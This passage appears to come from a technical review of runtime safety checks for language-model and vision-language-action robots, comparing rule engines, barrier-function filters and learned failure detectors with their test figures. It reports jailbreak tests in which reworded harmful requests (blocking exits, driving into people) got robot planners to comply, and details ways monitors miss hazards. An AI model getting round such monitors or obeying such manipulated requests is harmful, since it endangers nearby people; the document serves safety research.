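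In an example from the paper, a language model plans a trip to the toilet for a robot in the kitchen. It first proposes walking to the bathroom. The monitor detects that this step would violate a rule and removes it before the robot moves. After receiving an explanation, the model proposes going to the living room, which breaks another rule requiring the robot to enter the bedroom first. On its third attempt, the model proposes a permitted route through the bedroom and then the living room.

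Yang and colleagues have a language model translate each English rule into a formula, and an expert then checks the result. They cite research showing that even experts find it easier to check a formula than to write one. Their guarantee that the monitor detects every violation in advance assumes that the software always knows which statements are true. In their simulated experiments, the software read object positions and states directly from the simulator.

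### Dividing the work between a model and a rule engine

Four other systems combine a language model with ordinary code that applies the rules. They differ mainly in what the model writes and when.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, let developers write rules by hand or have a model draft them before the robot starts work. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. This one prevents a household robot from pouring water onto a laptop:

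```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger
    pour
check
    !is_into_wettable_object
enforce
    stop
end
```

Before every "pour" action, the software runs a short Python function that checks whether the target is on a list of things allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. If it isn't, the robot stops. The system could instead ask the user, have the language model reconsider, or carry out a preset corrective action.

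*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that interprets broad safety rules for the robot's current surroundings. In the experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas. GPT-4o receives these rules and the robot's map, which lists places, objects and the connections between them, and translates the rules into logical formulas. If the map contains a person, GPT-4o might write G(¬goto(person)), which forbids the robot from driving to that person at any step. An automaton then checks the proposed plan against all the formulas. The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.

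In *RoboSafe*, a vision-language model writes new predicates while the robot works. Some check whether the next action is safe in the present context, since a normally harmless action like turning on a microwave is unsafe with a metal fork inside. To write these, the model lists the visible objects and their properties. Other predicates check recent history against timing rules, which the model derives from the instruction at the start of a task. A prerequisite has the form "never A until B", such as never turning on the microwave until the fork is out. An obligation sets a deadline, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. An adjacency rule requires one action to follow another immediately. The Python interpreter evaluates all of these predicates. The software blocks an action that is unsafe in its context, and if a timing rule fails, it inserts the missing step into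 the plan.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which gives the language model less freedom. People write a library of hazard templates based on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots. The model lists a command's hazards and any missing facts, and the software matches each hazard to a template. The software then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or request information from a person. For "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", it might request the daughter's age. If a hazard matches no template, the software prompts the user to create one.

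For an accepted command, the software combines the matching templates into a contract. Invariants must be true at every step, guards must be true before particular actions, and the robot halts at once if an abort condition becomes true. A contract for the coffee could require that the cup stays upright (invariant), that the daughter is sitting down before the robot hands over the cup (guard), and that the robot halts if anyone comes within 30 centimetres of the moving cup (abort condition). The software predicts the state after each step of the plan and checks the contract with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. During the task, a monitor checks the contract again before and after every action.

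| System | People provide | The model writes | Ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Complete rules, or guidelines for the model | Optional: rules and their Python functions, before the task | Waits for triggers, runs checks, applies responses |
| RoboGuard | A few broad rules | Temporal-logic formulas for the current map | Checks the plan with an automaton |
| RoboSafe | Eight example tasks | Predicates for the task and for each action | Runs the predicates in Python |
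| SafeGate | Hazard templates | A list of hazards and missing facts | Decides on the command, builds the contract, checks the plan |

### How the tests worked and what they found

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against deliberate manipulation. They wrote seven harmful requests, such as blocking an exit or driving into a person, in ten wordings each, and tried every wording on three simulated maps, for 210 trials per attack method. Even without RoboGuard, the robot's GPT-4o planner refused almost all of the plain requests. When attack software reworded the requests, the robot carried out 92.3% of them without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The latter figure rose to 3.8% when the attack software could read RoboGuard's internal formulas, and to 5.2% when it could also read the robot's map. All ten harmless tasks still succeeded.

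With RoboGuard running on a real wheeled robot, none of 35 harmful requests succeeded. This is encouraging, but with only 35 trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 8%.

Wang and colleagues tested a robot on 250 hazardous household tasks from SafeAgentBench. With hand-written rules, the robot completed none of them, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. They then condensed the hazards into ten guidelines and asked o1, a leading OpenAI model at the time, to write the rules. They gave the model 25 of the tasks as examples and kept the other 225 for testing.

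The paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96% for o1's rules, but these labels are probably swapped. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of hazardous cases that the rules catch. The paper also describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which fits 215 of 225. No whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 correct alarms out of 303 do. If the labels are swapped, o1's rules missed only 10 hazardous tasks but raised 88 false alarms. One of its rules banned pouring outright, which would also prevent the robot from watering a plant.

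*RoboSafe* tested its safeguard on three GPT-4o household agents, also using tasks from SafeAgentBench. The safeguard cut the share of hazardous plans that the agents carried out from 84.11% to 4.78%, but their success on safe tasks also fell, from about 96% to 89%. It was much harder to get safe plans for longer tasks with timing rules, where the agents produced one in 10% of cases without the safeguard and 36.67% with it. The only physical test was two tasks on a small robot arm, and the safeguard stopped the arm in both.

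Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on a benchmark they wrote of 230 commands. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. GPT-4o with a simple prompt also accepted no unsafe commands, but it accepted only 43 of the safe ones. For the other 47 commands, which were ambiguous, the correct response was to ask for more information. SafeGate did so 28% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 91% of the time. SafeGate also blocked all 30 tasks in a simulated home, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well.

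These figures measure only SafeGate's decision on whether to accept a command. The contracts, the Z3 check and the runtime monitor ran in trials on a real robot, but the paper gives no counts for those trials, so the miss rates of these three safeguards are unknown.

Two of the systems did much worse when other researchers tested them. With AgentSpec's hand-written rules, no hazardous task succeeded in the developers' test. But in *RoboSafe*'s test, which drew on the same benchmark, agents with AgentSpec carried out about 66% of the hazardous plans. RoboGuard let through 2.3% of the manipulated requests in its developers' test and 39 of the 100 unsafe commands in SafeGate's test.

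The later tests differed from the originals. Ravichandran and colleagues built RoboGuard to check a plan against a map, whereas Obi and colleagues used it to judge commands. Researchers may also set up a rival system less carefully than their own. But written rules are also likely to work best on the hazards their writers had in mind. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the benchmark's risks, so a score of zero hazards shows that their language can express the right rules, but not that a developer would think of those rules for a new kitchen.

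### Four ways a rule-based check misses a hazard

Even perfect translation cannot catch a hazard that no rule covers, as in the 16 scenarios outside *LabGuard*'s schema. SafeGate reduces this problem by prompting a person about any hazard without a template, but only if its language model has listed that hazard. A command can also seem complete when an important fact is missing. In SafeGate's simulated home, RoboGuard accepted all ten tasks that were dangerous because information was missing, since none broke a stated rule.

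A rule can also exist but have the wrong meaning after translation. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, GPT-4o reasons that the robot must not block a doorway and should leave immediately if it goes there. It then writes

G(goto(doorway) → F ¬goto(doorway)).

The paper presents this formula as correct, but F means "at some step from now on" and sets no deadline. A robot could stand in the doorway for most of its plan and still satisfy the formula. To require it to leave at the next step, GPT-4o should have used the operator X ("at the next step"):

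G(goto(doorway) → X ¬goto(doorway)).

Step-by-step reasoning helps models translate rules into formulas, although it doesn't prevent every error. When GPT-4o wrote its formulas without reasoning first, the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a simulated office rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. In one case it banned the doorway completely and left out the rule about the person.

Even a correct condition is useless if the software never evaluates it. One of the traffic rules that o1 wrote for Wang and colleagues limited a self-driving car to 30 kilometres per hour in fog or rain, but the rule activated only in the fast lane. The acid rule has a similar gap because it covers only pouring, transferring and mixing. It would miss an accident in which the robot reaches for a pen and knocks the acid into an open flask of sodium hypochlorite. A VLA outputs small displacements of the hand without labels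 such as "pour", so other software has to recognise the action before the right monitor can activate.

Finally, a correct rule can run at the right moment but on wrong information. If someone has refilled a water bottle with bleach, the software's record still shows water, and the acid monitor allows the pour. RoboGuard depends on its map in the same way. In one trial on the real robot, someone asked it to find a person and collide with them, but the map contained no people at first. GPT-4o wrote no formula about people until the robot detected someone and added them to the map. If the detector had failed, RoboGuard would have had no rule about people to apply. Camera errors are especially serious when the policy uses the same images as the monitor.

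Most of these tests measured this last problem poorly or not at all. *LabGuard*'s replays used scripted states, so none of its 29 misses came from wrong information. In a real laboratory, wrong information would cause additional misses.

### What a formal proof covers

Developers can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that a checking program meets its specification. For a monitor, such a proof establishes a statement of this form:

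for every recorded state ŝ and every action a, if the program allows a, then φ(ŝ, a) is true.

Here φ is the specification, which combines all the written rules, and ŝ is the software's record of the world. The proof covers every combination of recorded state and action, including those that testers might not think of. It would reveal a function that compares the wrong two containers, or a monitor that doesn't activate for an action the specification applies to.

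But the proof does not show that φ contains every rule it should. If no rule covers the heat of a reaction, φ(ŝ, a) can be true while a flask is about to boil over, and the program will meet its specification and still allow the action. Similarly, if the original sentence about the doorway was mistranslated, a program can enforce the resulting formula without error and still let the robot block the doorway.

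The proof also does not connect the record ŝ to the true state of the world. In the case of the refilled bottle, ŝ lists the contents as water, so φ(ŝ, a) is true and the program correctly allows the pour. The robot then releases chlorine gas even though the proof is correct. To rule this out, the developers would also need a guarantee that the sensors and labels supply an accurate record, which no analysis of the program can provide.

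The record can also become outdated. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sends a robot to a point that is free when a language model writes the program, but an obstacle may have moved there by the time the robot sets off. The paper's system, VeBot, therefore checks the program in two stages. A compiler first looks for errors in the code, such as a negative distance or a missing start-up command. During the task, VeBot checks each instruction against the latest map and runs only the part it has verified. If the next instruction leads into an unmapped area, the robot moves closer, updates the map and continues checking.

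This keeps the record recent, but it can still be wrong. A laser scanner's beam can pass through a glass door, so the map may show free space where the door stands. VeBot would then approve the instruction to drive forward, and the robot would hit the glass.

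## Limiting the motion itself

The acid monitor checks named actions, such as "pour", which a VLA doesn't output. Without information about the task, a safeguard can still limit where the arm goes, how fast it moves and how close it comes to an obstacle.

### Joint, workspace and speed limits

The simplest limits are fixed numbers for each joint's angle, the hand's position and the speed of movement. Limits like these accounted for most of the improvement in *LabGuard*'s pouring test. Software can check all three from the joint readings alone, so a blocked camera doesn't affect these checks.

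Some widely used policies come without even these limits. Gupta (2026) points out in *How VLAs Fail Differently* that the script supplied with OpenVLA sends the policy's outputs to the motors without checking their range. Gupta's tool, SafeContract, adds limits to any policy. It moves an out-of-range target to the nearest permitted value, shortens steps that are too fast, and then applies the range limit again.

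The last pass matters when a joint starts outside its range. Suppose a joint may turn to at most 90 degrees and move at most 5 degrees per step, but someone has pushed it to 100 degrees. If the policy commands 110, the first pass reduces this to 90, the speed limit changes it to 95, and the last pass returns it to 90. The joint then moves 10 degrees in one step, because this procedure gives the range priority over the speed limit.

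Limits that are too tight interfere with good motions. Gupta found that a commonly used speed limit would have cut many of the human demonstrators' actions. SafeContract therefore takes its limits from recorded demonstrations. It sets the ranges by conformal calibration and the speed limits at the 99th percentile of each joint's step size.

### Speed violations and task failure

Gupta also tested in simulation whether signals in the motion predict that a robot will fail its task, using three policies. VQ-BeT builds its motions from a learned set of discrete movements, and Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a smooth motion. Each was tested on pushing an object to a target. ACT, which predicts actions in chunks, controlled two arms with a total of 14 joints and passed a cube between them. None of the three takes a language instruction, so they aren't VLAs in the sense used here.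 The table gives AUROCs from 50 to 100 runs per policy.

| Signal | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Speed violations barely predicted failure. For Diffusion Policy the AUROC was below 0.5, so successful runs tended to have more violations than failed ones. Gupta attributes this to larger and more confident movements in the successful runs. Reversals predicted failure much better, since a policy that keeps changing direction is usually making no progress. But Gupta computed the reversal rate over whole runs, so these figures don't show whether a monitor could raise the alarm before the failure.

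A robot can also fail without hesitating. Suppose a cook asks for the empty pan and the policy reaches for the pan of hot oil beside it. Every joint stays within its range, the hand moves at a moderate speed, and the path has no jerks or reversals. The same motion would be correct if the two pans had swapped places. A check that receives only the motion has no information about which pan is where or which one the cook wanted, so it has to pass both cases. Gupta accepts this limit and notes that detecting such errors also requires the images and the instruction.

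Speed limits are still worth having, because they reduce the harm when something else goes wrong. If a hand of effective mass m hits something that gives way like a spring of stiffness k, all its energy of motion goes into the spring at the moment of greatest compression. The peak force is then

F = v √(m k),

where v is the speed at impact. For an assumed mass of 4 kilograms and stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a hand moving at 1 metre per second causes a peak force of 316 newtons. At half that speed the force is 158 newtons, which is below the 200-newton cap that Fan and colleagues used. The speed limit has this effect whether or not any camera detected the person.

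Enforcing the limits may reduce task success. In 200 runs per condition, success fell from 58% to 57% with Diffusion Policy and from 56.5% to 54.5% with VQ-BeT. With ACT, it fell from 62% to 56%, or from 31 to 28 successes in 50 runs. Gupta presents this as enforcement without degradation because none of the differences is statistically significant. But 50 runs per condition are far too few to show that enforcement doesn't reduce success. The 95% confidence interval for ACT runs from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of about 13, and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 6 points would require roughly 1,050 runs per condition.

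### Control barrier functions

Fixed limits stay the same wherever the obstacles are. A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the distance, so the robot can move quickly in open space and has to slow down near an obstacle. In the simplest case the function is

h = distance to the obstacle − safety margin.

The safe set contains every position where h is at least zero. To keep the robot in this set, the filter requires at each control step that

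h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that an engineer chooses. It sets the share of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step. After t steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it can shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

The filter then selects the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now).

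Here u is the movement the robot will carry out. This is a quadratic program because it minimises a squared distance under conditions that are linear in u. A computer can solve a small one in about a millisecond or less.

Suppose the gripper is 10 centimetres from an obstacle and the margin is 2 centimetres, so h is 8 centimetres. With γ = 0.25, h must be at least 6 centimetres after the next step, so the gripper may approach by at most 2 centimetres. If the policy requests a step of 5 centimetres straight towards the obstacle, the filter cuts it to 2. In the next two steps the gripper may approach by 1.5 centimetres and then by about 1.1. If the obstacle is a flat wall and the policy also requests 3 centimetres of movement along it, the filter leaves that part unchanged because it doesn't affect the distance.

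If the obstacle is really 3 centimetres nearer than the software estimates, the gripper touches it when the estimated distance is still 3 centimetres and h is 1 centimetre. If the policy keeps pushing forward, contact comes in the eighth step, within 0.4 seconds at 20 steps per second. The filter has followed its rule exactly and could keep reporting that the robot is safe until the estimated distance reached the 2-centimetre margin. As with the tilt limit, a larger margin would allow for such errors, but here it would also keep the robot out of tight spaces.

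### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents AEGIS, which it describes as the first system to put a control barrier function behind a VLA. AEGIS has to find the obstacle before it can compute any distance. The vision-language model GLM-4.5V takes a camera image and the instruction and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second model, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image. The software converts the depth readings inside the box into 3D points, combines two camera views, discards outliers, and fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the remaining points.

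AEGIS represents the robot's hand as another ellipsoid and uses the gap between the two ellipsoids as h. At each step, the quadratic program adjusts the VLA's commanded movement, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle. The settings correspond to a γ of roughly 0.5 at 20 steps per second, which allows a faster approach than in the example above.

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark that adds obstacles to 16 household tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target object and one with the obstacle in the robot's path. Each version is run 50 times, for 1,600 runs in total, and a collision doesn't end a run.

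The VLA π0.5 avoided collisions in only 18.7% of runs when the hand could move but not rotate. With AEGIS it avoided them in 77.9%, and its task success rose from 50.9% to 68.1%. When the hand could also rotate, avoidance rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and success from 57.8% to 67.5%. Avoiding collisions improved success because a fallen obstacle can block the object the robot needs. On the long tasks with rotation, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that a detour can take the robot into positions that were rare in its training, such as higher above the table, and the policy may not recover from them.

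AEGIS still let the robot collide in 22% of the runs without rotation and 31% of those with it. Hu and colleagues attribute this mainly to errors in finding the obstacle: GLM-4.5V named the wrong object, the location was inaccurate, or the software discarded too many points and made the ellipsoid too small. The filter also covers only the hand, so it would not stop the robot's elbow from swinging into the cook's shoulder. The team also tested AEGIS on a real arm, using cameras to find obstacles, but the paper gives no counts for those trials.

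Unlike AgentSpec and RoboGuard, AEGIS performed about as well in outside testing as in its original paper. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) ran the published AEGIS code with a different vision-language model and measured collisions in 30.75% of SafeLIBERO runs, almost exactly the rate the original paper reported with rotation.

### Later filters for trajectories, moving hazards and the whole arm

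Three systems from 2026 extend AEGIS. One corrects a motion while the policy is still generating it. π0.5 produces each chunk of actions by flow matching, which refines random numbers into ten actions over ten rounds. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) adds a check to every round. The software predicts the hand's path from the unfinished chunk, applies the barrier condition to each pair of consecutive points, and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. The policy then continues from the corrected chunk. This lets the robot begin a gentle detour several actions before AEGIS would have intervened.

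AEGIS fits its ellipsoid at the start of a run and doesn't move it afterwards. A filter that does this can be almost useless when obstacles move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the obstacles by camera instead. In the paper's test on one group of tasks, the robot collided in 90.5% of runs with a filter that kept the obstacle position fixed, and in 90.0% without a filter.

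Agarwal's filter starts from a similar camera-based ellipsoid and moves it with the hazard. Every fifth control step, the software uses optical flow to measure how far a set of image points on the hazard has moved, then shifts the ellipsoid's centre to match. The filter also protects more of the robot, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm, but not the elbow or upper arm. Each of these five adds one condition to the same quadratic program.

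Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole arm and any object it is holding. Instead of fitting one shape to one obstacle, the software divides the workspace into small cells and marks those that contain something. It then computes h everywhere at once by solving Poisson's equation,

∇²h = f, with f negative in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle surface.

The solution resembles a sheet pinned down at the obstacles and pushed up between them, so h is positive in free space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface. The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. A grid with 1-centimetre cells throughout took about 260 milliseconds to process, too slow for moving obstacles. Wilkinson and colleagues use 3-centimetre cells for the workspace and 1-centimetre cells around the task, which cuts the time to 8.5 milliseconds.

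The table gives the simulation results, all with π0.5. Arrows run from the policy alone to the policy with the filter.

| Filter | Parts covered | Source of obstacle positions | Runs with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, with rotation (Hu and colleagues) | Hand | Simulated colour and depth cameras | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | Hand | Simulator state | 81.3% → 17.2% | 50.9% → 81.6% |
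| Multi-link filter, moving hazards (Agarwal) | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Simulated colour and depth cameras, with tracking | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| VLPSA (Wilkinson and colleagues) | Whole arm and held object | Noise-free simulated perception with true obstacle labels | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

English and colleagues report that constrained flow matching beats AEGIS on both measures, but the comparison is uneven. Their AEGIS figures match those that Hu and colleagues published for runs in which AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, while constrained flow matching received exact positions. It also seems to have had more time, which could account for part of its higher success rate. Hu and colleagues stopped most tasks after 300 steps, but in at least five scenarios with that limit, its runs averaged more than 300. The improvement on long tasks, from 43.8% with AEGIS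 to 76.8%, is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Wilkinson and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running AEGIS themselves under the same conditions, including the true obstacle labels. AEGIS avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs and VLPSA in 91.2%, but the robot completed 68.1% of its tasks with AEGIS and only 55.5% with VLPSA. It succeeded without a collision in almost the same share of runs, 54.4% with AEGIS and 52.1% with VLPSA. VLPSA mostly turned runs with a collision into runs where the robot hit nothing but didn't finish. In some of these, the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

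Most of VLPSA's advantage came from accounting for the held object. Without this, its avoidance rate fell to 76.7%, close to AEGIS's. A filter that ignores the pan in the robot's hand can keep the arm away from the cook and still let the pan hit the cook.

Agarwal's tests measured how much protection the filter loses by relying on cameras. When the hazard moved 30 centimetres away during the run, π0.5 disturbed it in 46.0% of runs without a filter. The rate fell to 30.3% with an ellipsoid that stayed at its starting position, 22.4% with one that tracked the hazard by optical flow, and 18.4% with the hazard's exact shape and motion from the simulator. Perfect perception would therefore have prevented only about a fifth of the collisions that remained with optical-flow tracking. In another test with stationary hazards, shifting the ellipsoid by 2.5 centimetres removed 8% of the filter's benefit,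 and shifting it by 5 centimetres removed 27%.

These collision counts use a strict criterion that includes any run in which the hazard moves by more than 1 millimetre. When only runs in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, Agarwal's filter reduced the collision rate across all six motion conditions from 53.9% to 13.2%.

There is less evidence from real robots. Agarwal tested a small arm that used a depth camera to locate and track a hazard while a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 tasks with the filter and 13 without it. Wilkinson and colleagues used two laser scanners and two stereo cameras to map the scene around a full-sized arm. In one continuous trial, the arm placed a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly entered its workspace. They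 report that h stayed positive throughout, but h is calculated from the filter's own map, so it can be positive while the arm is touching something, as the 3-centimetre example shows.

*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) also protects the whole arm, but without a barrier function. It samples about a thousand sets of joint angles from a region around the arm's current position. A simulator checks each one for collisions, and the software cuts away the unsafe parts of the region until a statistical test passes. With the paper's settings, the test gives 99.5% confidence that at most 2% of the remaining region would cause a collision. If the policy's action leads out of that region, the software shortens the action without changing its direction. The guarantee assumes obstacles that barely move, and a perception system has to supply their positions and sizes.

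### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand will not collide with the obstacle, but their robot collided in up to 31% of runs. The proof is correct but applies only when several assumptions hold, and other barrier filters rely on similar ones.

The obstacle's position has to be correct, or the margin has to be larger than the error. The software also has to find the right object. In one of Agarwal's conditions, the vision-language model's description led the detector to the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs, so the filter kept the robot away from something harmless instead of the hazard.

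The modelled shape has to enclose the whole obstacle. AEGIS removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, but these might include the neck of a bottle. The robot's own shape also matters. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that a held object stays fixed in the gripper, and they list slipping after the grasp as one cause of their remaining collisions.

The arm's dynamics, or how it responds to a command, must also match the model. The filters above compute h(next) assuming that the arm carries out the requested movement. If a heavy pan makes the arm coast for 3 centimetres after a command to slow down, and the gripper is 3 centimetres from the obstacle, the gripper will touch the obstacle even though the filter permitted the command. The robot must also start in the safe set. An object on a table is already touching something when the robot grasps it, so the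 robot starts outside that set, and the filter is guaranteed only to bring it back towards safety.

Faster obstacles require a higher control rate. Agarwal's hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, or 1.25 centimetres between position measurements. A person's arm moving at 1 metre per second would cover 25 centimetres in that time. The barrier condition in VLPSA includes a term for the hazard's speed, which Agarwal's lacks, but Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently fast obstacle will still get past their filter.

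Finally, a permitted action has to exist. In the earlier example, suppose a person's arm approaches by 5 centimetres in one step while h is 8. Even if the robot holds still, h falls to 3, but the condition requires at least 6, so the gripper has to retreat by 3 centimetres. A speed limit that would soften an impact can prevent this retreat. If it allows only 2 centimetres per step, no action satisfies both the speed limit and the condition. Agarwal's filter then carries out the policy's original action and records the event, which leaves the robot unprotected when it has the least room.

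## Choosing between written code and a learned detector

Written checks depend on a person or a language model anticipating the hazard. Learned detectors instead infer what to flag from recorded runs. Most developers label those runs by task outcome, but a few have trained detectors on examples of harm.

### Detectors that use the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) found that a VLA's internal features (the numbers it computes between the camera image and the action) drift into the same region in failing runs, even across different tasks. The paper's detector is a small network that takes these features from the VLA's last layer each time the policy produces a chunk of actions. It learns from successful and failed runs, and each run needs a label only for whether it succeeded, not for when it went wrong.

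*SAFE* tested the detector on three VLAs in simulation, with some tasks kept out of training. One version, which adds up a score over the run, had an average AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A much simpler method, which compares current features with those stored from good and bad runs, reached 0.81 and 0.74, so the trained network helped mainly on new tasks. On a real arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, the version that adds up a score did best.

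Failed runs are expensive to collect on real robots. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, do without them. They took 300 successful demonstrations and labelled every moment with the share of the run still remaining, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. A linear formula, called a probe, learns to estimate this share from the features of the VLA π0.5. The monitor then compares the estimate with the share that would remain in an average successful run:

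score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where t is the elapsed time and μ is the average length of a successful run. If successful runs take 20 seconds on average, 40% should remain after 12 seconds. A probe estimate of 0.7 gives a score of 0.3, which means the robot is behind schedule.

The score depends partly on elapsed time. After 30 seconds the expected share is −0.5, so the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that the task is finished. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so the monitor can flag them for their length alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not include a plain timer among their baselines. Comparing the monitor with one would have shown how much the internal features add.

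### Inconsistent, unfamiliar and uncertain behaviour

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, which also needs no failed runs. Sentinel uses the overlap between successive action chunks. A policy might predict 16 actions, execute eight, and then predict the remaining eight again from a new image. One part of Sentinel, STAC, samples many chunks at each step and measures how far the old and new predictions for the same moments differ. Large differences indicate erratic behaviour. But a robot can also fail while its predictions stay consistent, for example by holding an empty gripper over a shelf, so Sentinel adds a vision-language model that checks from images whether the task is progressing.

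Sampling many chunks is slow with a large VLA. The original STAC used 256 samples, but in *SAFE*'s tests even ten made π0 take 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST, a related VLA, 2.2 times as long. With ten samples, STAC had the highest AUROC of any method for π0-FAST on new tasks (0.85), but for π0 on the same benchmark it was no better than guessing (0.48). These tests left out Sentinel's vision-language model, so they don't measure the whole system.

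*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, a detector that combines measures of novelty and uncertainty. To measure novelty, it trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has random, fixed weights, on features from successful runs. The novelty score is the difference between the two networks' outputs, which is small in familiar scenes and larger in unfamiliar ones. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks and computes the entropy of the proposed actions, which measures how widely they scatter. Variance would be misleading because if a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, its sampled actions have a large variance even though each option is clear.

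FIPER raises an alarm only when its novelty and uncertainty scores both stay high over a short time window. A new tablecloth may raise the novelty score without affecting the policy, and a brief hesitation may raise the uncertainty score in a run that succeeds. In tests on three simulated and two real tasks, with altered objects or starting positions to provoke failures, FIPER caught 91% of the failures and raised false alarms on 35% of the successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms on 95% of the successful runs. The policies were small models trained for a single task, not VLAs. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the test tasks, both for FIPER and for the methods compared with it, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

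### A test of learned detectors on the same runs

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested most of these methods on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. The table gives the AUROC for whole runs. To measure performance on unseen tasks, they trained each detector on three of the six tasks and tested it on the other three.

| Detector | Trained on failed runs | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | Time per verdict |
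|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, summed score | Yes | 0.930 | 0.896 | 0.12 ms |
| Progress Probe | No | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.026 ms |
| FIPER, novelty only | No | 0.874 | 0.661 | 0.25 ms |
| FIPER, uncertainty only | No | 0.793 | 0.843 | 1.1 ms |
| STAC | No | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.40 ms |
| Robometer, a fine-tuned vision-language model | Yes | 0.922 | Not tested | 550 ms |

SAFE and the Progress Probe lost little accuracy on unseen tasks, while the novelty score lost a lot. This is expected because every new task looks novel. The test ran FIPER's two scores separately, although FIPER depends on combining them.

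Detectors with a high AUROC could still raise alarms late. With thresholds set for 5% false alarms, the Progress Probe had caught 19% of the failures by the middle of the run and 64% by the end. SAFE's recurrent version, which has a memory of earlier steps, had caught 37% and 72% at the same points. No detector caught more than 11% in the first quarter of the run.

The results on a real arm, from 20 runs on each of six tasks, are less clear. The Progress Probe's moment-by-moment AUROC was 0.92 for carrying an open bag of candy but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, far worse than guessing. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that a few spilled beans cover too little of the image to change the features. However, a probe trained without the pouring task scored 0.84 on it, so these per-task figures may be mostly noise. The paper also reports that the probe has the best average, 0.78, but the probe's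 six listed scores average 0.72, below the 0.76 for an older method, FAIL-Detect, calculated the same way.

### Setting the threshold with conformal calibration

All of these detectors output a score, and a developer has to choose the threshold above which it triggers the alarm. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from successful runs so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. SafeContract used the same method to set the ranges of a robot's joints.

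Suppose a developer records 19 successful runs and wants false alarms on at most 10% of future successful runs. The developer notes the highest score in each run and sorts the results. These scores are invented:

0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43, 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.62, 0.71.

With n runs and a false-alarm target α, the threshold is the score at position

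k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The 18th score is 0.62, so the alarm sounds whenever a score exceeds 0.62.

This reasoning does not depend on the shape of the distribution. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the other 19, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.62 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance. *SAFE* and Römer and colleagues also apply this principle to thresholds that vary during a run, because scores tend to change as a task proceeds.

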